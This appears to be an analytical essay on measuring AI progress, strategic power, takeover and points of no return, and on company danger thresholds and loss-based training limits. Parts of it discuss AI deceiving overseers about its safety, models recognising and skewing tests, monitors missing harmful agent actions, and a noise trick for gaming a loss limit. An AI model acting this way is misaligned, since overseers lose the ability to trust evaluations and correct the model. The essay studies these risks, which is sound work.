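In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought base a forecast of takeoff on total labour. They estimate that the computing power for running AI is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that efficiency gains let the same computing power do about 10 times as much work each year as the year before. Together, these would let the AI population grow about 25-fold a year, even if each copy became no more capable. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They conclude that AI could plausibly drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade.

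Their argument explains why a steady trend could feel sudden. Suppose AI does 1 unit of research for every 100 that people do, and people's output stays the same. After a year of 25-fold growth, AI does 25 units, and the combined total has risen by 24%. After another year, AI does 625 units, and the total has grown almost sixfold, although AI's output grew at the same rate in both years.

Diminishing returns to parallel work are a weaker objection than they seem. To compress a century into a decade, research has to run ten times as fast on average. With λ at 0.5 that takes 100 times the labour, and with λ at 0.25 it takes 10,000 times. At 25-fold growth, getting there takes 1.4 years in one case and 2.9 in the other. Even at 4.6-fold growth it takes 3 and 6 years. (Both calculations ignore the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find, which would raise the amount needed.)

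Other assumptions matter more. The 10-fold efficiency gain applies to a fixed level of ability, so if developers keep moving to larger models, the number of copies of the best one grows more slowly. Adding AI's research to people's also requires a value for q, and a low value delays the crossover. Research also has bottlenecks, as other work does. If waiting for cells to grow or equipment to arrive takes a tenth of research time now, and AI can't shorten the wait, research can't speed up more than tenfold.

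### When the two come apart

The two quantities have recently risen together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI says this gain was larger than the trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The scenarios below separate the two quantities, and both scenarios start with 10 million copies of a model that scores 174.

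| | Flat quality, more labour | Better quality, fewer copies |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Capacity grows 4.6-fold a year for two years, and nobody builds a better model | A new model scores 200 but needs 20 times as much computation for an hour's work, and the number of chips stays the same |
| Best ECI score | 174 | 200 |
| Copies | 212 million | 500,000 |
| "The best system is taking off" | False | True |
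| "AI labour is taking off" | True | Only if an hour of the new model's work is worth well over 20 of the old one's |

If quality is flat, tests of each new model show no improvement, and takeoff appears to have stalled when measured by the ECI. But with 21 times as many copies and an exponent of 0.5, AI contributes 4.6 times as much effective input to work that copies can share. Employers could replace many more people at jobs the model already does well, with large effects on wages, and criminals could attempt many more attacks of a familiar kind.

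In the other scenario, revenue and output might hardly move at first because there are so few copies. But such a model could solve problems that 10 million copies of its predecessor couldn't, and if its developer used it only for AI research, outsiders might see neither its scores nor its effects. The shortage of copies might not last long. A commenter on Li and Bye's article says the prices AI companies charge for their models fall by 50% a quarter. If running costs fell that fast, then after about 13 months the new model would cost no more to run than the old one had.

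## Measuring strategic power

Strategic power is an actor's ability to get its way against the resistance of others, so it depends on them as well as on the actor's own AI. Neither the quality of the best AI system nor the total amount of AI labour is therefore enough to predict who would win a conflict.

Suppose an AI can break into 90% of last year's computer networks. Its owner has a lot of power if nobody else has anything like it, but may have hardly any if the defenders had the same AI six months earlier and used it to fix their weak points. The model's test scores are the same in both cases. Similarly, if every country's AI becomes twice as capable, the countries may all produce more, but the balance of power between them may not change.

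Power also depends on resources and access. As pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas cyberweapons need only a computer. Another factor in the essay is how long someone would have to control an AI to carry out a plan. A plan that takes a year is useless to a rogue employee who has control for a few hours.

### Could a small lead be decisive?

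Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the extreme case of strategic power a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) quotes his definition, under which an actor's lead in technology and other areas is large enough that it could achieve "complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without using it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that even gradual progress could produce one:

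1. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years' worth of progress takes between about four months and three years.
3. Leads of about a year are common in technology, and an AI project could keep its lead by keeping its discoveries secret. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

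The leading AI project wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world, because it could use everyone's published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the third step, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the leader has 100 secret discoveries and its rivals make 100 discoveries a year, so they are a year behind. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000. Leads measured in months therefore tend to shrink as general progress speeds up, especially if most of the leader's progress comes from public research. But a commenter suggested that power may depend more on the number of secrets than on the number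 of months, and Kokotajlo thought this plausible.

A second objection is that one project is tiny compared with the rest of the world. In a 2014 discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of $1 billion. He noted that even if its productivity rose 1,000-fold, making it equivalent to a $1 trillion project, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. AI companies have grown a lot since then. OpenAI's revenue and losses in the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $84 billion a year, so a 12-fold rise in productivity would take it to the same $1 trillion.

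Christiano also thought that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it seize theirs. He found it more plausible that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company needn't fight a government if it can gain control from within, for example through lobbying.

Sytsma's report for the research organisation RAND examines whether leads in AI last. Rivals can copy and invest, and a shortage of chips can limit how much AI the leader puts to work. In the report's simulations of two competing economies, some leads faded and others grew until the follower could no longer catch up. A lead could grow this way even without AI that improves itself, because wider use of AI produced data for better models or because profits paid for more chips. A chip shortage can therefore slow the leader or, if the leader can outspend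 its rivals, keep them out.

The size of a lead today doesn't show whether it will shrink or grow. If followers close 30% of the gap each year, only 17% of it is left after five years. If the gap widens by 30% a year, it is 3.7 times as large after five years. Sytsma therefore recommends tracking what makes the gap grow, such as the pace of hardware investment, instead of waiting for capability milestones. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people stay in control of it, so it can't show how likely either outcome is.

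Whether a lead becomes decisive is also separate from whether capability jumps. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists Kokotajlo as expecting a decisive advantage without a discontinuity in AI development, and Christiano as expecting neither.

### A simple model of a contest

Economists have a standard formula for turning relative strength into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies it to wars, election campaigns and lawsuits:

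win probability = a^k / (a^k + b^k)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two sides, and k sets how much an advantage in strength matters.

| Advantage in strength | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 52% | 55% | 59% | 72% |
| 1.5× | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 2× | 67% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |

When k is high, smooth growth in strength can shift power abruptly. Suppose one side's strength relative to its rival doubles every four years. Its chance of winning takes about 25 years to rise from 10% to 90% if k is 1, about 6 years if k is 4, and 2.5 years if k is 10, even though its strength follows the same curve in all three cases.

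A high k also makes alliances more powerful. For example, a leader with a strength of 2 might face ten rivals with a strength of 1 each. If they all fight separately, Hirshleifer's version of the formula for many contestants gives the leader a 17% chance of winning when k is 1 and 62% when k is 4. If the rivals combine their strength, the leader's chance stays at 17% when k is 1 but falls to 0.2% when k is 4. Kokotajlo expects coalitions to be harder to form for AI research than for trade, because he thinks the research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face.

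A value of k is meaningful only for a particular measure of strength. If one side is twice as strong in one unit and four times as strong in another, k has to be half as large in the second unit to give the same chance of winning. The formula also needs a ratio scale, so it cannot be used with ECI scores, which are not on one.

Hirshleifer describes an alternative that uses the difference between the two strengths, for which an interval scale is enough:

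win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)))

A side that commits nothing to the contest is certain to lose in the ratio version if the other side commits anything, but it keeps some chance of winning in the difference version. Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited open battlefields where both sides are well informed, and the difference version suited conflicts where there are places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired. Conflicts involving AI could resemble either.

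### What would show the value of k?

Estimates of k from historical battles differ widely by period. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated k at about 0.70 from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and about 3.42 from 188 cases in the Second World War. Under these estimates, a side with twice its opponent's strength would win 62% of the time in the first period and 91% in the second.

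The difference may partly arise because the older dataset counts soldiers, while the newer one uses estimates of combat power. A headcount ignores training and weapons, so it is a less reliable measure of relative strength, which lowers the estimate of k. Commanders who expect to lose badly may also avoid battle, which leaves fewer one-sided contests in the data.

For AI, the most useful evidence would come from repeated contests between sides with a known difference in ability. For example, researchers could run many cybersecurity exercises in which the attackers' model is better than the defenders' by varying amounts. If attackers with a twofold advantage won 80% of the exercises, their odds would be 4 to 1 and k would be 2. Attackers with a fourfold advantage should then win 94%. If they won only 85%, the formula would be wrong for that kind of contest.

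Such exercises would still leave out how AI ability becomes usable force. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) treats military capacity as something each side produces from economic inputs. This production step can magnify the effect of a lead in AI ability. If capacity grows with the square of AI ability, and k is 2 for capacity, then k is 4 for AI ability. But if factories or trained soldiers are the bottleneck, better AI may add little capacity, and even a high k for capacity won't make an AI lead decisive.

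### Four partial measures

Nobody can observe strategic power directly, so people measure things that contribute to it. The most common measure is the leader's lead in months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. That gap averaged 8 ECI points, which would take about seven months to gain at the index's recent trend of 14 points a year, so the length of a lead depends on how one measures it.

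These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. If the leader's best secret model is six months ahead of its best public one, and its rival has no secret models, a public lead of four months is actually a lead of about ten. Rankings also leave out these models, and they don't show the size of the lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index in July, which restarted the argument over how far behind China is.

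Another measure is an actor's share of computing power. If AI does most of the work in an economy, the amount of AI someone can run becomes a main source of economic power, as Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had roughly 8% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, assuming each of Nvidia's newest chips then in use was worth about 2.5 H100s. But a share of chips doesn't show how good the models running on them are, or whether a government could take the chips away. A company might also be using most of its computing power to serve customers.

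In computer security, the important quantity is the advantage of attack over defence, such as how much it costs to break into a system compared with protecting it. Epoch AI's count of about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities disclosed in June 2026 is only indirectly related to this advantage. It shows that people are finding many more flaws, but a disclosed flaw helps defenders if they fix it quickly and attackers if they don't. To tell which side is gaining, we would also need to know how long the flaws stay open and how often attackers exploit them before defenders fix them.

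Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation with an AI, but it is harder to tell how much power a given change in opinion would bring. If an AI moves 2 in every 100 voters from the leading side to the other, it reverses a 51–49 vote but doesn't change the winner of a 60–40 vote. The average effect on the public also may not show whether an AI can persuade the people whose decisions matter most. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI with harmful goals might only have to convince the people in charge that its safety measures had worked, which many respected people would already be saying.

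### The point of no return

Even a perfect measure of power might not show when it is too late to act. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the point of no return, when those trying to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to do so, could come years before any AI controls a government or an army. He gives three examples:

| What happens | Why it may be too late | What the charts might show |
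|---|---|---|
| A developer has a superhuman AI in a secure test environment, but nobody knows how to make it safe | Other developers will soon release their own, and there isn't time to persuade them not to | Nothing, if the model is secret |
| Weaker AI systems spread through the economy faster than safety research advances | So many people profit from AI that slowing it down is politically impossible | Steady growth |
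| AI becomes very persuasive but not very capable otherwise | Public debate becomes too hostile and confused for governments to take the risks seriously | Little change in general ability |

The last column is an inference from how the charts work. None of the examples requires a bend in a capability curve, and in the third example, general ability may be unremarkable.

Economic output could also miss the point of no return, for reasons beyond its lag behind ability. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but Kokotajlo points out that a single copy might be enough to guide a political faction from behind the scenes. Countries might also keep their best AI research to themselves, so it never reaches the wider economy.

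Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone watching only output would have noticed the change about 150 years late. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison, which shows only that power can shift before growth speeds up.

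The economic effects might come first instead, because there are many more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return. Kokotajlo answers that noticeably faster growth might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and by then AI could probably also cause at least one point of no return. He doesn't claim to know which would come first.

Strategic power is hard to measure because it depends on what people could still have achieved, which nobody can observe. People may also lose influence gradually over several years, rather than on a single date. But they can estimate deadlines for particular actions. For example, if a law would take three years to pass and enforce, but the companies it covers will be powerful enough to block it in two, its supporters are already too late, regardless of AI's measured capabilities.

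## Setting danger thresholds on a continuous scale

If the chance to act can pass before any chart shows it, someone has to decide in advance how capable AI may become before stricter rules apply. AI companies do this with danger thresholds, which are stated levels of capability that call for extra safeguards or a halt. Capability rises gradually, so a model just below a threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it, but a company must either release a model or not.

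Laws often set thresholds on a continuous scale, such as a minimum driving age of 18, even though people don't suddenly become safer drivers when they turn 18. But a driver's age is easy to check, whereas AI companies have to estimate a model's ability from tests with wide margins of error, and that ability may double within months.

A danger threshold needs only a reliable ranking, because the spacing of the scale doesn't affect whether a model has passed a fixed level. Deciding how far below the threshold to stop is harder, because the right margin depends on how fast models are approaching the threshold.

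### What the companies have written down

Anthropic published the first such thresholds in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The table compares one biological and one AI-research threshold from each of three companies. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

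| Company | Biological threshold | AI-research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use biological or chemical weapons that could do catastrophic damage | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research |
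| OpenAI ("High" level) | AI gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind | AI helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with its historical pace |

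The companies' biological thresholds are similar, but their AI-research thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's measures how much a model helps each researcher, while Google DeepMind's and part of Anthropic's measure the speed of progress. If an assistant doubled each researcher's output, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. A company could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold well before progress doubled.

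Anthropic defines doubled speed as making two years' worth of progress in one. If effective compute used to grow 9-fold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year to meet that definition, which is twice the old pace on a logarithmic scale. The old pace must be measured over at least three generations of models, so one unusually good release can't set the baseline.

None of these definitions includes a test score. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

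Anthropic also changed what follows from crossing a threshold. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. In the version adopted in February 2026, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, though it says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic and other companies behave.

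Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

### From a harm to a cut-off

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers in this industry group test for dangerous abilities. They usually start with a comparison that takes little effort. If a new model does worse on biology tests than an older one they judged safe, they may not need to go further. If it does better, they can test for "bottleneck" skills, such as laboratory work, that most attackers would fail without. The most direct method is to simulate a large part of the threat.

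Suppose a company wants to know whether a model would help novices make a biological weapon.

1. **Harm.** The company decides which event it wants to prevent and who might cause it.
2. **Proxy test.** It can't test the harm itself, so it asks 100 novices to carry out a safe imitation of the key laboratory steps. Half of them may use the model.
3. **Cut-off.** With advice from biologists, it decides that raising the success rate by 20 percentage points would be too much.
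4. **Margin for error.** Without the model, 5 of 50 novices succeed. With it, 13 of 50 do. The increase is 16 points, which is under the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 31. With a margin of error of 15 points, the company could be reasonably confident of staying under 20 only if it measured an increase of about 5 points or less.
5. **Margin for progress.** The company allows for how much better its models will get before the next test.

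The time horizon, which recently doubled about every 3.6 months, is a convenient measure for the last step. If a company tests every four months, the horizon can grow between tests by a factor of

2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.16

Suppose the company wants extra safeguards in place before any of its models reaches a 40-hour horizon. At this pace, it has to act once a test shows about 18.5 hours. If a model tested at 25 hours, which is still well below 40, its successor would reach 54 hours by the next test.

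The margin depends heavily on how often the company tests and how fast models improve:

| Time between tests | Margin if horizons double every 7 months | Margin if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 2 months | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 4 months | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 10× |

Safeguards take time to build as well. If they take two months, a company that tests every four months needs the six-month margin.

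Measurement error can matter even more than progress. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, about 5.5 times the central estimate of 12. Allowing for an error that large as well as four months of progress requires a margin of 5.5 × 2.16, or nearly 12-fold. The company would then have to act when a model reached 3.4 hours, which Opus 4.5 had already passed. More precise tests would let the company wait longer without taking more risk.

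On the ECI, the margin is a number of points instead of a multiple. At 14 points a year, a four-month margin is 4.7 points. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points above the previous record, so a single release can use up the whole margin.

A pre-2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it did not specify that distance numerically. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model met the condition.

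### A line or an estimate

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that outsiders can hold a company to it. A company that has promised to add safeguards at a certain level can't easily decide, after building a profitable model, that the level was too strict.

A danger threshold works only if people can agree on whether a model has reached it. Anthropic and METR, for example, disagreed about how close Anthropic's research speed-up was to twofold. A company's obligations may differ between a speed-up of 1.97 and one of 2.03, even though the true risk is nearly the same.

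A threshold also covers only abilities that someone thought to define. OpenAI (2025) tested its o3 and o4-mini models in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and placed both below its "High" level in all three, but those results couldn't reveal dangers in other areas.

The alternative is to estimate the risk directly. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which weigh what its models can do against the safeguards in place. An estimate like this has no artificial line and can count a good safeguard as well as a dangerous skill. But it rests on many guesses. Suppose that each person who attempts a biological attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI:

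| Estimate | Attempts per year | How much AI multiplies the chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 1.5× | One in 222 years |
| Middle | 100 | 3× | One in 33 years |
| High | 300 | 10× | One in 3.3 years |

I made up these inputs, but each would be hard to rule out, and the results differ 67-fold. A company that wants to release its model can choose the low estimate without saying anything provably false.

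Someone also has to decide how much risk is too much, which is still a threshold, but on risk instead of capability. I think fixed capability thresholds and risk estimates work better together. Reaching a fixed threshold can force a company to stop and investigate, and a risk estimate can inform what it does next. Anthropic suggests something similar when it says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The exact position of each threshold also matters less when there are several small steps.

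In practice, companies don't always wait for a line. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. That reason compares the pace of AI with the pace of safety work, instead of comparing one model with a cut-off. (Earlier that month, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.)

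### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve partly to argue for shared safety standards based on pretraining loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would agree on a first limit, with more to follow, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning.

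Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be, but he expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and current methods of checking models to get less reliable. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.73 in November. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in a little over two months and 0.68 in just under four. A company that tested every four months could pass through the whole range between two tests.

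The strongest argument for using loss is that nobody has to know in advance which ability will be dangerous. Pachocki says that he doesn't know what the next abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. A limit on loss would still apply, and unlike a limit on compute, it would also reflect better algorithms. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis than compute alone for this reason. He also quotes Cotra, who calls loss a natural measure to build limits around.

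oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit, though Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool. One is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and the much more capable o3 would have been on the same side of almost any limit.

Developers can also change a model's loss per token, even by accident, without changing what the model can do. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. With 10% more tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 would show 0.69 and appear to be inside Pachocki's range. OpenAI staff replied that Pachocki wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard.

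Cheating would be harder to correct. A developer could mix 5% random noise into its model's predictions, then switch the noise off after the loss is measured. The noise would multiply the probability of nearly every correct token by 0.95. Since −ln 0.95 is about 0.05, a model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a measured loss of 0.73. An inspector with full access to the model would probably notice this, but there may be subtler tricks. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

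Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit blocks progress in pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can reward a model for getting them in ways that nobody intended. A limit meant to give safety research more time could therefore make the models harder to control.

Such a shift would also weaken the limit. Ivanov looks at how much open-weight models improved at a fixed loss and concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though even that might be better than doing nothing, or might be the right amount of slowing.

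Research wouldn't stop at the limit either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's warning that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, lifting the limit after two years would release all that progress at once, and the first new training run could get nine times as much from the same compute. The pause would also depend on nobody stealing the new methods in the meantime.

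For this reason Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks limits on models are the wrong tool and prefers caps on compute or a mandatory delay before developers can use a new model. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue. This seems to me the most serious problem with common limits. Developers could fix the tokenizers within weeks, but without an agreed milestone they would either stay at the limit indefinitely or drop it when the pressure became too great.

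### Several measures and outside checks

Kaplan would instead track several things at once, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and others, and wants outside evaluators to audit what developers do. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff.

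Using several measures makes cheating harder, because a trick that changes the loss won't change the result of a test of whether a model can evade monitoring. But developers still need a rule for combining the measures. Suppose each of three measures has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of flagging a harmless one, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
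|---|---|---|
| Stop if any measure raises an alarm | 0.8% | 27% |
| Stop only if all three do | 49% | 0.1% |

The same three measures can make a very strict policy or a very weak one, depending on the rule. If the companies don't choose the rule beforehand, they can wait for the results and pick one that lets their model through. In practice, the measures' errors also tend to overlap. For example, a model that recognises when someone is testing it might produce misleading results on all three.

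Even a good combination of tests for individual models would not measure how fast research is moving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is writing a separate policy on this, because rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

### Which measures have tracked danger?

AI hasn't yet caused harm on the scale that these thresholds are meant to prevent, so nobody can check which measure would have predicted it. The evidence comes from tests and smaller harms, and it depends on four things that people often fail to distinguish.

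Measures of general ability have been most useful for ruling danger out. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a model clearly weaker than one already judged safe probably doesn't need expensive further tests. A high general score is less informative about danger. The ECI, for example, includes so few cybersecurity tests that it was little help in anticipating the surge in disclosed software flaws in June 2026.

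Tests of specific harmful skills measure danger more directly. A test of finding and exploiting software flaws would have been a much better guide to the rise in disclosures than a mathematics test. But experts can only test for skills they have thought of, and Pachocki hopes a limit on loss would cover the ones they miss.

Propensity is how inclined a model is to do harm when it can. Two equally skilled models can differ greatly in propensity, and no capability measure would show the difference. Anthropic's August report assesses propensity separately from hidden abilities. Its stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that abilities and propensities could change suddenly as models grow.

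Access is what a model can reach and who can use it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Access matters just as much when the model itself misbehaves. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI requires only a "moderate" ability to act independently and deceive people, along with heavy reliance on the AI and extensive access to sensitive systems.

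Suppose a company's AI agents do a million tasks a day, 1% of which involve sensitive systems, and the model attempts something seriously harmful in 1 of every 10,000 of those. That is one attempt a day. If monitoring catches 95% of attempts, one gets through every 20 days. If the company then lets its agents use sensitive systems in 10% of tasks, one gets through every two days. The danger has grown tenfold, but the model's loss, test scores and time horizon have not changed.

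## Checking whether different measures agree

Agreement between two measures of AI progress is strong evidence only if one could be wrong without the other. Suppose each has a 38% chance of showing an acceleration that never happened, which was the average false-alarm rate when Ho and colleagues simulated their index. Both would be wrong 14% of the time if their errors were independent, but 38% of the time if they shared the same fault.

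The answer to whether AI progress sped up in 2024 depends on this difference. The ECI and METR's time horizons both began rising faster around then, and people cite each as support for the other.

### Epoch AI's evidence

Epoch AI first tested for a speed-up using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new ECI record and fitted a line with one bend to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, nearly 90% faster.

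A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two with a statistic that penalises extra parameters. It favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1. The size and date of the bend are less certain, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

The same method found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024, a figure that has to refer to doublings, not minutes.

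In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which compared four measures:

| Measure | How Epoch AI prepared it | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Added an older score for GPT-3.5 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Took the logarithm | Yes |
| Maths index | Combined results on individual questions from several maths tests, using a logistic curve | Yes |
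| WeirdML index | Did the same for one programming test, after adjusting for lucky guesses and unreachable top scores | No |

In this study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data and checked how well each predicted the models of the next six months. It then added the next data point and repeated the process. On the three measures that sped up, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study supports a speed-up but can't establish how large it was.

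The two analyses seem to disagree about timing, but this could be because the first analysis required its two lines to meet. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and just outside its confidence interval. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain of 3 points and also made the trend 7 points a year steeper, lines required to meet would do so 3/7 of a year, or about five months, before the sudden gain.

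### A possible shared fault

Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the upward bends in the ECI and the time horizons may both come from how their tests are combined. In each case, the best models moved from easier tests to harder ones that separate models more sharply, which could make steady progress look like an acceleration.

METR's shortest tasks are mostly single steps, such as choosing the right file, while most of the longer ones are more like chains of steps. As with all-or-nothing scoring, a small increase in the success rate on each step can greatly increase the success rate on the whole chain. METR fits a single curve to each model's results on both kinds of task, so the curve can't be steeper for the chains.

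Suppose steady progress adds 0.6 a year to models' log odds of success on single steps and 1.2 a year on chains of steps. If the fitted log odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the time horizon appears to double once a year while models are mastering single steps and twice a year after that.

Lewis has some evidence for this. The share of METR's tasks that models complete starts to rise faster at about 25%, which is roughly where the single-step tasks run out. METR's curves also predict more success on short tasks than models achieve. Oddly, editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its 50% time horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

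For the ECI, the change came from many new tests in 2024, mostly of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. These have steeper slopes than the older tests and suit reasoning models. Lewis thinks they may have skewed the index towards what the newest models did best. WeirdML, the measure with no acceleration, is a single test with a shallow slope, so no such change could affect it. He also thinks the maths index bends less than the ECI, which would fit his explanation, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

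### What the shared fault leaves unexplained

Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The ECI gives each test its own slope, so it may have properly corrected for the steeper tests, in which case the acceleration is real. The older tests might also look shallow only because they are too easy for most models in the data.

The WeirdML result fits other explanations equally well. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup that Epoch AI says companies haven't focused on in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real bend.

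Comparing companies gives a better check. If sharper tests caused the bend, every company's scores should bend as its models reach those tests. nostalgebraist's observation that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 counts against this. Epoch AI's scores give these rates:

| Company | Earlier rate, in ECI points a year | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 15 (GPT-4o to GPT-5.2) |
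| Anthropic | 12 (Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus) | 13 (Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5) |

Each rate is based on two models, and the 2023 scores could be off by about ten points. Still, Anthropic's models passed through the same range of scores with hardly any change in pace, so sharper tests alone seem unlikely to explain the bend.

Tests that favour reasoning could explain it, since OpenAI had reasoning models first. But in that case OpenAI's models really did get better, quite suddenly, at the kind of problem the new tests contain. It is less clear how far the improvement extended to other work. Epoch AI shares this doubt, because the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and maths, where computers can easily check answers. METR also warned in January 2026 that other reasonable ways of extending its set of tasks could produce quite different trends.

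### How to compare two measures

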